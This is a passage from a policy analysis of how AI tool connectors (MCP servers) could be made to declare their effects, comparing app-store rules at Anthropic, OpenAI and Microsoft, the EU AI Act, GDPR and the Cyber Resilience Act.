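Anthropic's directory lists only a small fraction of published MCP servers. Those servers probably account for a much larger share of use, because Anthropic offers the same catalogue in all its Claude products and suggests listed connectors during conversations. That exposure gives developers an incentive to comply with the directory's requirements.

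But users can also connect to unlisted servers. Anthropic describes a supported arrangement in which a developer lists a connector with safe defaults and gives enterprise customers a separate address for a version with broader permissions. Anthropic doesn't review connectors that customers add this way, so it may never check the version that can do the most damage.

Payments are a more serious gap. Both stores ban tools that transfer money, though Anthropic's policy allows exceptions with written permission. The bans protect the stores' users, but they also mean that store rules do little to label the payment tools that Stein counted for the UK's financial authorities.

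Microsoft's position is less clear. Its plugin format has a data-handling field, but that doesn't show that Microsoft requires accurate answers or that its reviewers test them.

### What the law requires

No general law appears to require developers to declare in machine-readable form what an AI tool does, although a particular country or sector may have a narrower rule. Some laws cover parts of the problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires companies that collect personal data to tell people who receives it and how long they will keep it. A privacy notice in ordinary prose can satisfy that duty, but a client can't easily act on one.

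The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer to requiring a common standard. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 25 will require the provider of such a system and the suppliers of tools built into it to agree in writing on the information the provider needs. The article doesn't set a common format, and it exempts most tools released under free and open-source licences. It also usually wouldn't cover a mail integration that a user adds to an ordinary assistant.

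The best precedent for a compulsory declaration is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to draw one up for most software and connected devices sold in the EU, covering at least the components each product uses directly. Under the Act as adopted, the main duties apply from December 2027, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

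The Act imposes the duty but lets the European Commission specify the format later, taking existing standards into account. Legislators could do the same for tool effects, so they wouldn't have to define "destructive" themselves. Manufacturers must show the component list to authorities on request but don't have to publish it. Keeping that list private makes sense because it can help attackers, but declared effects are useful only if clients and users can read them.

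The Act is a weaker precedent for making manifests accurate. Software can generate much of a component list from the product's files, and an inspector can check the list against those files, but no program can reliably tell from the code of `search_mail` what the developer's company does with stored messages. The Act also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially and generally doesn't cover standalone online services, so a similar law for AI tools would miss many hobby projects and remote servers unless legislators broadened its scope.

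### Speed, reach, enforcement and power

| Route | Speed | Reach | Enforcement | Power for large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | Months for a new hint, at least a year to remove an old one | Every MCP tool, in principle | None by itself | Moderate: they employ many contributors |
| Store rules | Weeks | Listed tools only | Rejection and removal | High: each firm writes and judges its own rules |
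| Law | Years | Tools supplied in one jurisdiction | Fines, if authorities can inspect | Lower over the rules, but small developers find compliance harder |

Store rules are the quickest way to get more tools labelled, but they also carry the greatest risk to competition because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft build both clients and tools. Under OpenAI's guidelines, plugins should offer functions its products don't already have, so adding a mail feature to ChatGPT could weaken a rival integration's claim to a listing. Anthropic can remove software at any time and for any reason. It also promises free listing and the same review for every developer, which is useful, but it alone interprets those promises.

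An open standard would limit this power if the stores enforced shared definitions instead of their own. A developer could then label a tool once, and outsiders could check whether a store was right to reject a label. The stores would still control who gets listed. The companies could begin with the two disagreements in the table of hints, since several of the people who would have to settle them are already in the same interest group.

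For tools outside the stores, the services that issue credentials may have more influence than either the MCP project or a law that is still far off. Google already reviews apps that request broad access to Gmail. As part of that review, it could require developers to declare their tools' effects, whichever client the user prefers. A bank or payment company could do the same before letting an agent's tool move money. This would give another group of large firms power over developers, but those firms can enforce part of a declaration by refusing calls that exceed it.
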